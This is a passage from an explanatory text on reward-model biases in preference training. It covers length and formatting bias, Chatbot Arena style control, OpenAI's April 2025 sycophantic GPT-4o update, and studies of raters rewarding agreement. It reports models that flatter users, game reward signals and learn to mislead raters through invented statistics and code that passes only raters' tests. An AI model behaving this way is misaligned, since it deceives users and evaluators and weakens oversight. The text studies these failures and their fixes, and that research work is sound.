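One round of DPO multiplied the odds of bold text by about 12, and three rounds multiplied them by about 100 with the same total number of prompts. In the three-round version, the policy generated new answers at the start of each round and the reward model judged them. As bold text became more common, it could affect the outcome of more comparisons. Each round also made the current policy the new base policy, so the KL penalty did not count how far the policy had already moved.

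The win rate tripled between the first row and the third, while mathematics accuracy rose by only four points. Some of the increase in win rate may reflect real improvements in open-ended answers. But AlpacaEval corrects only for length, and its judge also gives higher scores to answers with bold text and lists, so the benchmark may have rewarded the same formatting as the reward model did.

### Preferences that people share, and ones they don't

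A reward model that favours lists may be reproducing its raters' taste, or it may favour them more strongly than any rater did. To tell these cases apart, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared models' preferences with people's on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list structure, jargon, vagueness or sycophancy.

For each feature, a language model rewrote the answers to 100 questions to exaggerate that feature, for example by padding a concise reply with redundant phrases. It then rewrote each exaggerated answer into a plain one, so that both answers in the final pair had the same traces of rewriting. Three people judged each pair. The researchers measured skew, which is how often a model prefers the exaggerated answer, and miscalibration, which is how often its choice differs from the human majority's.

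Across all the features, the reward models preferred the exaggerated version in more than 60% of cases and disagreed with the majority in about 40%, compared with about 50% for a coin toss. Disagreement varied widely between features. The models chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, but people chose it nearly as often, and the models disagreed with the majority in only about 15% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with the majority more than half the time.

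Bharadwaj and colleagues then examined 2,500 comparisons from the data used to train these reward models. Annotators had chosen the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained it. Answers with jargon may have won because they were also more expert or more complete. When jargon was almost the only difference between the answers, people no longer favoured it, but the reward models still did.

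Skew alone is weak evidence of how strong a bias is. A reward model always gives the same answer the same score, so even a tiny bonus for lists would decide every pair of otherwise equal answers. Miscalibration above 50% is better evidence of a real error, because a model that merely applied people's general preference too rigidly would still agree with the majority most of the time.

Bias that comes from the raters needs different treatment from bias that the reward model introduces. Raters prefer lists, so even a reward model that matched their judgments perfectly would reward lists, and strong optimisation can exaggerate that preference. Developers must either limit the optimisation or override some of the raters' choices. A preference for jargon that raters do not share is an error in the reward model, and better training data can reduce it without overriding their choices.

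### Votes and style on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the votes into a ranking, with one score for each model instead of one for each answer, so it can rank two models even if they have rarely been compared directly. Developers cite these rankings when they launch new models, which gives them a reason to train for whatever voters like.

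In August 2024, the researchers behind the site asked why GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced "style control", which separates the effect of length and Markdown, the simple markup that produces headings, bold text and lists. In simplified form, the new formula is

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + w × (style of A's answer − style of B's answer)),

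where s is a model's score and w is the weight that voters in general give to style. The real version has a separate term for each style feature. The method estimates the model scores and the weights together, from the same votes.

Suppose model A beats model B 62% of the time. Without style control, this gives A a score lead of 0.5. If A's answers are longer, and the extra length is worth an estimated 0.3, based on votes across the whole site, A's lead shrinks to 0.2. The formula then predicts that A would win only 55% of the time if both models wrote answers of equal length.

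Arena's ranking changed when style was controlled for. The researchers later noticed that newer models had also become more emotionally expressive, and in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji count and the answer's sentiment to the style features.

The most public dispute over the rankings followed in April 2025, when Meta released its Llama 4 models. Meta's announcement cited an Arena score of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick, which put it in second place. The score belonged to an experimental chat version that Meta had optimised for conversation and did not release. Arena published more than 2,000 of this version's contests, which showed that its answers were often long, chatty and full of emojis. Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to appeal to human preferences, and revised its rules for submissions. The version that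 Meta released came 32nd when Arena tested it.

The two versions may have differed in more than style, so the drop does not measure the effect of emojis and length alone. It shows that a company could gain many places by tuning a model for Arena's voters, and that the resulting rank was a poor guide to the model people could download. Arena had also allowed some developers to test several unreleased variants in private and publish only the best score. This is best-of-N applied to whole models, and it selects partly for lucky scores.

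### When a longer answer is the better one

Length often isn't a fault, though correcting for it assumes that it is. Singhal and colleagues concede that longer answers may be more informative, which would make length legitimate to reward. Formatting can help too, and the people in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study clearly liked structured answers. LMSYS argues that people care about how an answer is expressed as well as what it contains.

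Style control cannot determine how much of style's effect on votes is legitimate. If good explanations tend to be long, the formula may attribute to length some votes that people cast for the explanations, and so lower the scores of the models that explain most. Arena acknowledges the same problem with sentiment, since a positive tone may accompany better answers.

Controlled pairs avoid part of this difficulty. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, the added words carried no useful information, so a preference for them could not be a preference for completeness. But such pairs don't show how long an answer should be when the extra words do carry information.

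Length and polish can also outweigh accuracy. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji gave human and machine judges answers with deliberate flaws, and found that the judges sometimes rated answers with factual errors above answers that were short or ungrammatical. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) propose a standard under which a reward model may prefer long or short answers, as long as this preference never makes it choose a wrong answer over a right one.

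### Attempts to remove the bias

Singhal and colleagues found that changing the training algorithm did little to stop answers from getting longer. They tried a stronger KL penalty, a length penalty and a rule that excluded very long answers from training. Wherever training worked, the answers were still longer than the original model's, and the length penalty worked on only one of the three datasets.

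Changing the data produced one clear success, on Stack. Comparisons were discarded until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. The resulting policy wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than before training, and beat the standard PPO policy 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the same treatment reduced the reward model's accuracy to 52.6%, little better than chance. On RLCD, it hardly changed the correlation between score and length.

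Zhang and colleagues found that removing formatted answers from their data deleted 57% of the comparisons, and the reward model trained on the remainder was less accurate. They instead built a reward model with two outputs, one for quality and one for format. Training fits the sum of the two scores to the preference data, while an extra term in the training objective pushes any correlation with the number of bold words or list items out of the quality score and into the format score. Developers can then discard the format score. The preference for bold text fell from 89% to 50.5%, and the preference for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little change in accuracy on a standard benchmark.

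This method works only for features that somebody has thought of and can count. *DynaCF* (2026) similarly criticises many existing corrections for depending on a fixed list of shortcuts.

Bharadwaj and colleagues instead created new comparisons from pairs in which neither answer showed a given bias. They rewrote the losing answer to include the bias and kept the original winner. Training on these pairs reduced average miscalibration from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the reward models' overall score on the benchmark barely changed. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy.

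The design of the new pairs helps explain this mixed result. The feature appears only in losing answers, so the reward model learns to penalise it. That helps when the reward model had overvalued the feature, as with jargon. With lists, its preference had already matched people's, so the new training made it value them less than people do.

### One bias in place of another

Fein and colleagues found the same overshoot in some leading open reward models. They prepared three answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems: a correct one, an incorrect one of similar length, and a version of the correct one padded from an average of 171 words to 477. Only the oldest of the five reward models they tested favoured padding. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, penalised it and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above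 a long correct one.

When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", the five models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. All five preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to the same answer stated with doubt.

Fein and colleagues corrected these biases without retraining. A reward model represents each answer internally as a vector, a long list of numbers, before it computes the score. The researchers averaged the vectors of the padded answers, did the same for the concise ones, and took the difference between the averages as the direction that stands for length. If p is this direction, scaled to length 1, and h is the vector of a new answer, the correction replaces h with

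h − (p · h) p,

which removes the part of h that points along p and leaves the rest unchanged.

The correction narrowed the accuracy gap between long and short answers, whether the reward model had favoured length or penalised it. It also reduced the bias against answers that express doubt and a bias towards answers in certain positions. It did not work well for sycophancy, or for a tendency to score answers by how closely they resemble the writing of particular language models. Fein and colleagues suggest that these last two biases are too entangled with context and real quality to lie along a single direction.

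Penalising long answers can make them shorter but damage other behaviour. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning and subtracted a penalty for each token from the reward. The answers became shorter, as intended, but they also expressed more confidence, and the model's accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same, so a developer who used only that test would have missed the damage. In runs without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at their original levels, which suggests the penalty caused the changes.

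The covariance formula for light training suggests one way this can happen. Subtracting λ × length from the reward changes a behaviour by roughly a further

−βλ × Cov(behaviour, length).

If confident answers tend to be shorter than hedged ones, confidence has a negative covariance with length, so penalising length alone also makes the policy more confident. Lamparth and colleagues describe the effect more generally as optimisation moving to other features that the reward model still overvalues. Zhang and colleagues had seen a possible example in an open reward model. After other researchers corrected several of its biases, but not its bias towards lists, it favoured lists 84% of the time, up from 68.5%.

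Developers usually test a correction to a biased reward on a fixed collection of answers. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score on such a collection can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifted the bias or overcorrected, even if the true quality of every answer is known. The collection may contain few answers like those the policy will give after training against the corrected reward. The researchers reviewed 30 published corrections and found that none came with enough evidence to rule out these failures. They recommend optimising against the corrected reward from at least two different starting policies, then checking correctness and any changes in length, confidence and sycophancy.

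## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably more sycophantic, too ready to flatter users and agree with them. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two posts explaining what went wrong. The posts are useful evidence, although OpenAI was describing its own mistake and gave few figures.

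### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI's longer post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives the dates. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched early usage and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday they saw that the model was not behaving as expected. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

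Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI saw this as a risk to mental health, because many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first and shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from ChatGPT users. OpenAI considered these votes useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also included changes involving fresher data and memory, which lets the model draw on what it knows about a user.

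Each of these changes had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each may have helped make the model sycophantic in combination with the others. The company believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the votes had probably amplified the shift, because user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

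An invented example shows how changes that look harmless can add up. Suppose flattering answers to a prompt receive 0.5 less reward than candid ones, and each of two changes raises the reward for flattery by 0.3. With either change alone, flattery still receives 0.2 less than candour, but with both it receives 0.1 more. If 20% of the base policy's answers are flattering and the developers train with β = 2, the share after training is 8% with neither change, 14% with one and 23% with both. Training therefore increases flattery only when both changes are made.

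OpenAI's account of how it trained and reviewed the update is strong evidence because it knew these facts directly, but its explanation of what caused the flattery is more tentative. Neither of its posts gives the weight of the new reward based on user votes or the result of training the same model without it, so we can't tell how much of the flattery came from the votes. OpenAI had also seen ChatGPT's memory feature worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

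### Why the review missed it

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's ability and behaviour, asked experienced staff to try it, and checked its safety. It also gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on different groups of users. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but none of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy.

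Some of the expert testers noticed that the model "felt" slightly off. Nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few people's impressions. It released the update because users had reacted well to it, and later described this as "the wrong call".

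The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because both relied on similar evidence. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, users' choices between answers, and patterns of use. A model that has learned to win votes through flattery will therefore tend to do well on these tests. The expert testers' impressions were one of the few sources of evidence that did not depend on whether users enjoyed the answers.

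In May 2025 OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to consider blocking a launch over behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the A/B results were good. It planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some updates early. In the first post, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

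### How votes become a reward for agreement

Shapira and colleagues worked out when raters' preference for agreement ends up in the reward. They consider prompts in which the user holds a mistaken belief, and divide the answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the mistake. The mean reward gap is the average reward of the agreeing answers minus that of the correcting ones, with each answer weighted by how likely the base policy is to give it. The covariance result described earlier implies that light training makes the policy more sycophantic when this gap is positive.

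Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting answer, which Shapira and colleagues call mixed pairs, can create the gap. A comparison between two agreeing answers can show which one raters prefer, but not whether they would prefer either to a correction. If the data contained no mixed pairs, the reward model could add ten points to every agreeing answer and still predict the recorded choices equally well.

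To measure the raters' leaning, the researchers take the average log-odds over mixed pairs:

B = average of ln(P / (1 − P)),

where P is the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing answer. They call B the mixed-pair bias. It is zero if raters are indifferent on every pair, and each pair on which they prefer agreement pushes it up. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the log-odds for a pair are simply the difference between the two answers' rewards. If raters' choices follow that formula and the reward model has learned it perfectly, B therefore equals the mean reward gap.

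This bias differs from a political slant because raters may favour agreement with the user whether the user supports or opposes a policy. A dataset with equal numbers of users on both sides can therefore still teach the reward model that agreeing is good.

### When most votes favour agreement

Even if agreeing answers win most comparisons with corrections, they may not score higher on average, because log-odds depend on how strongly raters prefer an answer as well as on which answer they prefer. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing answers are polite and beat a correction 60% of the time, which gives each log-odds of 0.41. The tenth is offensively servile and wins only 1% of the time, which gives log-odds of −4.60. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds are −0.09. The reward model therefore gives agreeing answers a lower average score than corrections, and very light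 training makes agreement slightly rarer.

Shapira and colleagues proved that such cases exist however often agreement wins, as long as it sometimes loses. But in this example, the protection disappears once β exceeds about 0.1. Stronger training makes the servile answer so rare that its low score no longer matters, while the polite ones become more common. At β = 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.35, even though a developer who looked only at average rewards would have expected them to fall.

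Real raters may also make choices that no set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce. The researchers constructed a case with four answers in which B was 0.32 but the mean reward gap was −0.07. They also proved that the gap is at least

B − ε / (δ(1 − δ)),

where ε is the reward model's average error in predicting P, and all the actual and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. For example, if the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is two percentage points, the gap must be positive when B is above 0.22. Raters who chose the agreeing answer 56% of the time on every mixed pair would be just past that limit.

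### Reward models that favour the user's mistake

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement in practice. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 correcting ones, then scored them with three public reward models, the largest of which had about 7 billion parameters.

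On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, answers that agreed with the user had a higher average score than answers that corrected the user. The figure was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. Corrections scored higher on the remaining prompts, so the reward models did not reward agreement in general. Best-of-N made agreement more common on the prompts where it scored higher and less common on the rest.

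To produce the answers, the researchers instructed the model to support the user in one case and to put accuracy first in the other, which could also have changed the tone or length of the answers. Part of the measured preference may therefore be a preference for an encouraging style. Some of the questions were also odd choices for a test of truthfulness. One was "What is your favorite color?", with the user suggesting blue.

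### Whether raters prefer agreement

Researchers at Anthropic looked for this leaning in real preference data about a year and a half before the GPT-4o incident. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They used a form of logistic regression to estimate how each feature affected the rater's choice when the others stayed the same.

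Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response raters preferred, though not always the best. Raters also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed the probability that a response was preferred by more than about six percentage points, so the preference for agreement was mild. Together, the 23 features predicted 71.3% of choices in unseen data, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model that Anthropic had trained on the same data.

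A larger study by researchers at Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker and more varied preference for agreeable answers. The study used a language model to judge how far each answer in three public datasets agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows, in percentage points, the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

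| Dataset | All comparisons | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's data (HH-RLHF) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right, and agreeing with a correct statement isn't sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter because they generally like agreement. But in Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on answers to their own prompts, raters strongly favoured agreement with invalid claims about morals and relationships. Of the three datasets, Arena most resembles the votes OpenAI had added to its training.

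Even raters who reward agreement only when it is right can contribute to sycophancy. If most users in a dataset make valid claims, agreeable answers will usually win, and a reward model may learn to favour agreement even when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train a reward model on the data to test it.

### People who liked the flattering model

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how such answers affect the people who receive them. They first gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum's readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases on average.

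The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in such a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or critical.

After a sycophantic reply, participants were more convinced that they had been right. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28% and 21% in the imagined disputes and by 10% in the real ones. Participants in the sycophantic condition apologised or admitted fault in 50% of the examined messages to the other person, compared with 75% in the other condition. Yet participants rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say that they would use the model again.

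Participants' views of the dispute did not differ significantly with the reply's tone, warm or neutral, or when they were told a human had written it. A developer could therefore make a model sound less gushing without removing the effect of its sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues also found that sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's perspective less often, which may partly explain the effect.

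The experiments compared endorsement with criticism but had no neutral condition, so they cannot show how either differs from a non-committal reply. They also measured what people intended to do after a single exchange. Even so, they show why a vote at the end of a conversation is a poor measure of good advice. The vote records that the user liked the reply, but not that the user then didn't apologise.

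The results also suggest that OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction may not correct the bias if people who receive flattery are satisfied and come back. Cheng and colleagues did not follow participants for long enough to see whether the appeal wears off.

### Rating the replies to one's own prompts

A thumbs-up vote usually comes from the person who wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such ratings lead to more sycophantic reward models than ratings by independent people. A user with a mistaken belief tends to think an answer confirming it is correct, whereas an independent rater may not share the mistake. Even if the conjecture is right, independent ratings may not remove the bias entirely, because raters who don't share the belief could still favour agreement as the kinder response.

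Nobody has tested this directly. The comparison between the three datasets partly fits it, since the preference for agreement was smallest in Community Alignment, where researchers recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. But the datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions, and any of these could be responsible. A direct test would have both the user and an independent person rate the same answers, then train a reward model on each set of ratings.

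Independent raters also sometimes prefer sycophantic answers. Sharma and colleagues asked crowdworkers to choose between persuasive answers that agreed with a misconception and answers that corrected it and explained why. The crowdworkers had not stated the misconception themselves and could not look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

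### Sycophancy before preference training

Models can be sycophantic before they receive any training on preference data, which is one objection to blaming that data. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 at the very start of reinforcement learning, and suggest that pretraining and imitation of sample answers had contributed to it. Optimisation against the reward model had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat users' mistakes. Best-of-N sampling made a related model less likely to repeat users' mistakes or change its answers to suit their beliefs.

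The researchers reply that training should have removed sycophancy if the reward model strongly penalised it, but sycophancy remained. To test how much a better reward could have helped, they instructed a model to be sycophantic and had it write 4,096 answers to each prompt. On the hardest misconceptions, the answer that Claude 2's reward model ranked highest was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. With an ideal judge that always preferred a truthful answer, the figure would have been about 25%.

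The objection is compatible with Shapira and colleagues' theory that the reward can amplify a tendency to agree only if the tendency already exists. OpenAI's explanation also implies that GPT-4o had such a tendency, since the company says its primary reward had been holding sycophancy in check. The user votes may have done more to remove that restraint than to teach the model a new habit.

### Penalising agreement with mistakes

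Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that stops preference training from increasing sycophancy. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's mistaken belief and 0 if it corrects it. Training then uses the reward

r − λA, with λ = max(0, (1/β) ln(m₁/m₀)),

where m₁ is the average of exp(βr) among the base policy's agreeing answers and m₀ is the same average among its correcting answers. In the example with nine polite answers and one servile one, m₁ at β = 1 is 1.35 and m₀ is 1, so the penalty is ln 1.35, or 0.30. This exactly cancels the increase in agreement.

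The penalty makes all agreeing answers less likely by the same factor, so it preserves the ranking among them and among the corrections. The researchers proved that, of all policies no more sycophantic than the base policy, the resulting policy is closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary training produces. Calculating λ separately for every prompt would be impractical, so they suggest a single value that prevents sycophancy from increasing on average.

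They have not tested this penalty in a full training run, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling by subtracting a similar measure of agreement from the reward. To use the method, a developer needs to know when users are mistaken and to detect agreement reliably. Under strong optimisation, a policy could learn to endorse a mistake in ways the detector misses, such as by leaving out the facts against it. The penalty also returns sycophancy only to the base policy's level, so any sycophancy from before preference training remains.

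Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for replacing some human feedback with written rules or judgments by other models. But a model acting as judge can also reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Although they did not mention sycophancy, the criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

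They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning, using criteria for either a value or its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to promote the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. The difference grew throughout training, from 0.3 percentage points after ten steps. The researchers had chosen these 20 values because they seemed likely to produce this effect. Among 20 values chosen at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it.

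### Sycophancy in newer models

The same team measured sycophancy in 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their test consists of 3,298 messages designed to draw out undue agreement, for instance through flattery, hostility or emotional pressure. A language model graded the answers and counted agreement as a fault only when the user's claim should have been challenged. Its grades matched those of human experts on about 93% of held-out examples.

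The models' rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. This wide range suggests that developers can largely avoid this kind of sycophancy, at least in single replies. On average, the models gave in 34.2% of the time to users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of the time to users who seemed open to it. Because the messages were artificial and designed to provoke agreement, these figures do not show how often the models flatter people in ordinary use.

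When the researchers placed a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points. It rose in all 14 models, and the increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. OpenAI had suspected that memory contributed to some of GPT-4o's sycophancy, and these results make that more plausible. A test that includes no information about the user can therefore underestimate how sycophantic a model will be once it has a memory of them.

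## Wrong answers that raters found convincing

ChatGPT users who gave a thumbs-up to flattery may simply have enjoyed it. Raters trying to identify the correct answer can also reward a wrong one if they have no time to check it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how a model's training affects such raters' judgments by comparing their verdicts with known correct answers.

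### More approval without more accuracy

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two possible answers and wrote an argument for its choice. Raters could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test. Raters had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own tests.

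The researchers hired 35 experienced readers for the first task and 10 students with Python experience for the second. They paid more for correct verdicts and did not tell raters whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters, using PPO. For the reading questions, they tried two reward models, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a third, so they wrote a rule to imitate raters. In a pilot study, raters had typically checked a program with two or three simple tests. The rule therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. Its results correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between raters.

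| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. When the model had been trained on judgments of arguments, raters did worse than chance. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise. Raters didn't try less hard, either. They used the full three minutes on the reading task, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on those it wrote before training.

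### What the answers did to pass

On the reading questions, the model invented evidence both before and after training. The earlier inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer, but the later ones were more plausible. In an argument about open-access publishing, the trained model made up economic statistics, and the rater cited them as a reason for agreeing. The trained model also defended one answer consistently, whereas before training it sometimes began by defending answer A and ended by defending B.

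After training, the model's faulty programs could pass all of the three to five tests that a rater wrote, even though the model had never seen those tests. Before training, its faulty programs typically failed the first test. The trained model's programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made them harder to read, so raters had to rely on tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the rater tried but only 26.8% of the official tests. The program from before training passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its clear layout made its mistake easy to find.

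### Why this needs no intent

An answer's score can reflect only what the rater or reward model could judge. If a right answer and a wrong one look equally good to them, both get the same score. The feedback then doesn't measure correctness, just as it didn't measure statements of uncertainty in the earlier example.

Suppose half of a base policy's answers are right, and raters approve every answer that looks convincing. Training then triples the odds of a convincing answer.

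| Kind of answer | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Right and convincing | 25% | 39.5% |
| Wrong and convincing | 20% | 31.6% |
| Right but unconvincing | 25% | 13.2% |
| Wrong and unconvincing | 30% | 15.8% |

In this invented case, training raises approval from 45% to 71% but accuracy only from 50% to 53%. Raters accept 40% of wrong answers before training and 67% afterwards. Training raises the probability of all convincing answers by the same factor, so a convincing answer is no more likely to be right than before. The calculation doesn't assume that the policy represents the rater's beliefs or aims to mislead them.

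### A dispute about the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that flaws in the set-up probably inflated the effect. The reward models for the reading task did not receive the story, so they could judge only whether an argument sounded right. The model being trained received only the beginning of each story. GPT-4o, which they used as a judge, rated 86–88% of these shortened stories as lacking enough information to answer the question. When they reran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

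They then repeated the version based on Arena votes, but gave the whole story to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to 50%. When they kept the new model and prompts but withheld the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. The original decline may therefore have depended partly on Llama 2 or the original prompts.

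Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two versions. They found that the programming set-up had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real raters can't check long texts either. But the original paper had not mentioned that the reward models were not given the story, and it presented the training as standard practice.

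The experiment is good evidence of what can happen when a reward cannot depend on correctness, but not of how often it happens when developers give the reward model what it needs to judge correctness. Even the critics accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

### Assertive answers hide their errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether an answer's wording affects how many errors people notice. They used hidden instructions to make several models write in an assertive, cautious, complex or simple style. Crowdworkers, who were told to check claims on Google or Wikipedia, then marked factual errors. The researchers checked a sample of 300 answers more carefully themselves. The table shows the share of answers in which each group of checkers found a factual error, leaving out refusals.

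| Style | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% |

The researchers counted about twice as many errors in the assertive answers as in the cautious ones, but crowdworkers marked less than a third as many. Complex wording made little difference to what they marked. The researchers' percentages are rough, since they come from about 60 answers per style, and the researchers knew what they were testing. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong.

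The crowdworkers earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, at a median rate of over £13 an hour, which implies they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair. That leaves little time to look anything up. Their general impression of an answer also seems to have affected the errors they marked. When the researchers showed them an answer written for a different prompt, they marked more factual errors, although being off-topic doesn't make a claim false.

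Other crowdworkers, asked to act as users of the chatbot, scored the answers overall from 1 to 5. Factual errors lowered these scores much less than refusals did. Assertiveness correlated with the overall score at 0.68, so a reward model trained on such ratings could easily learn to favour it. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, was more assertive than other models whose answers got similar scores. They call this preliminary evidence that training on human feedback increases assertiveness, because the models differed in other ways.

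### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4 came close to this on questions from the US medical licensing exam. Answers it gave an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5's answers at a similar level of confidence were right only 55% of the time.

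Researchers often measure the mismatch by sorting answers into groups by confidence and calculating the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in group) × |accuracy in group − average confidence in group|.

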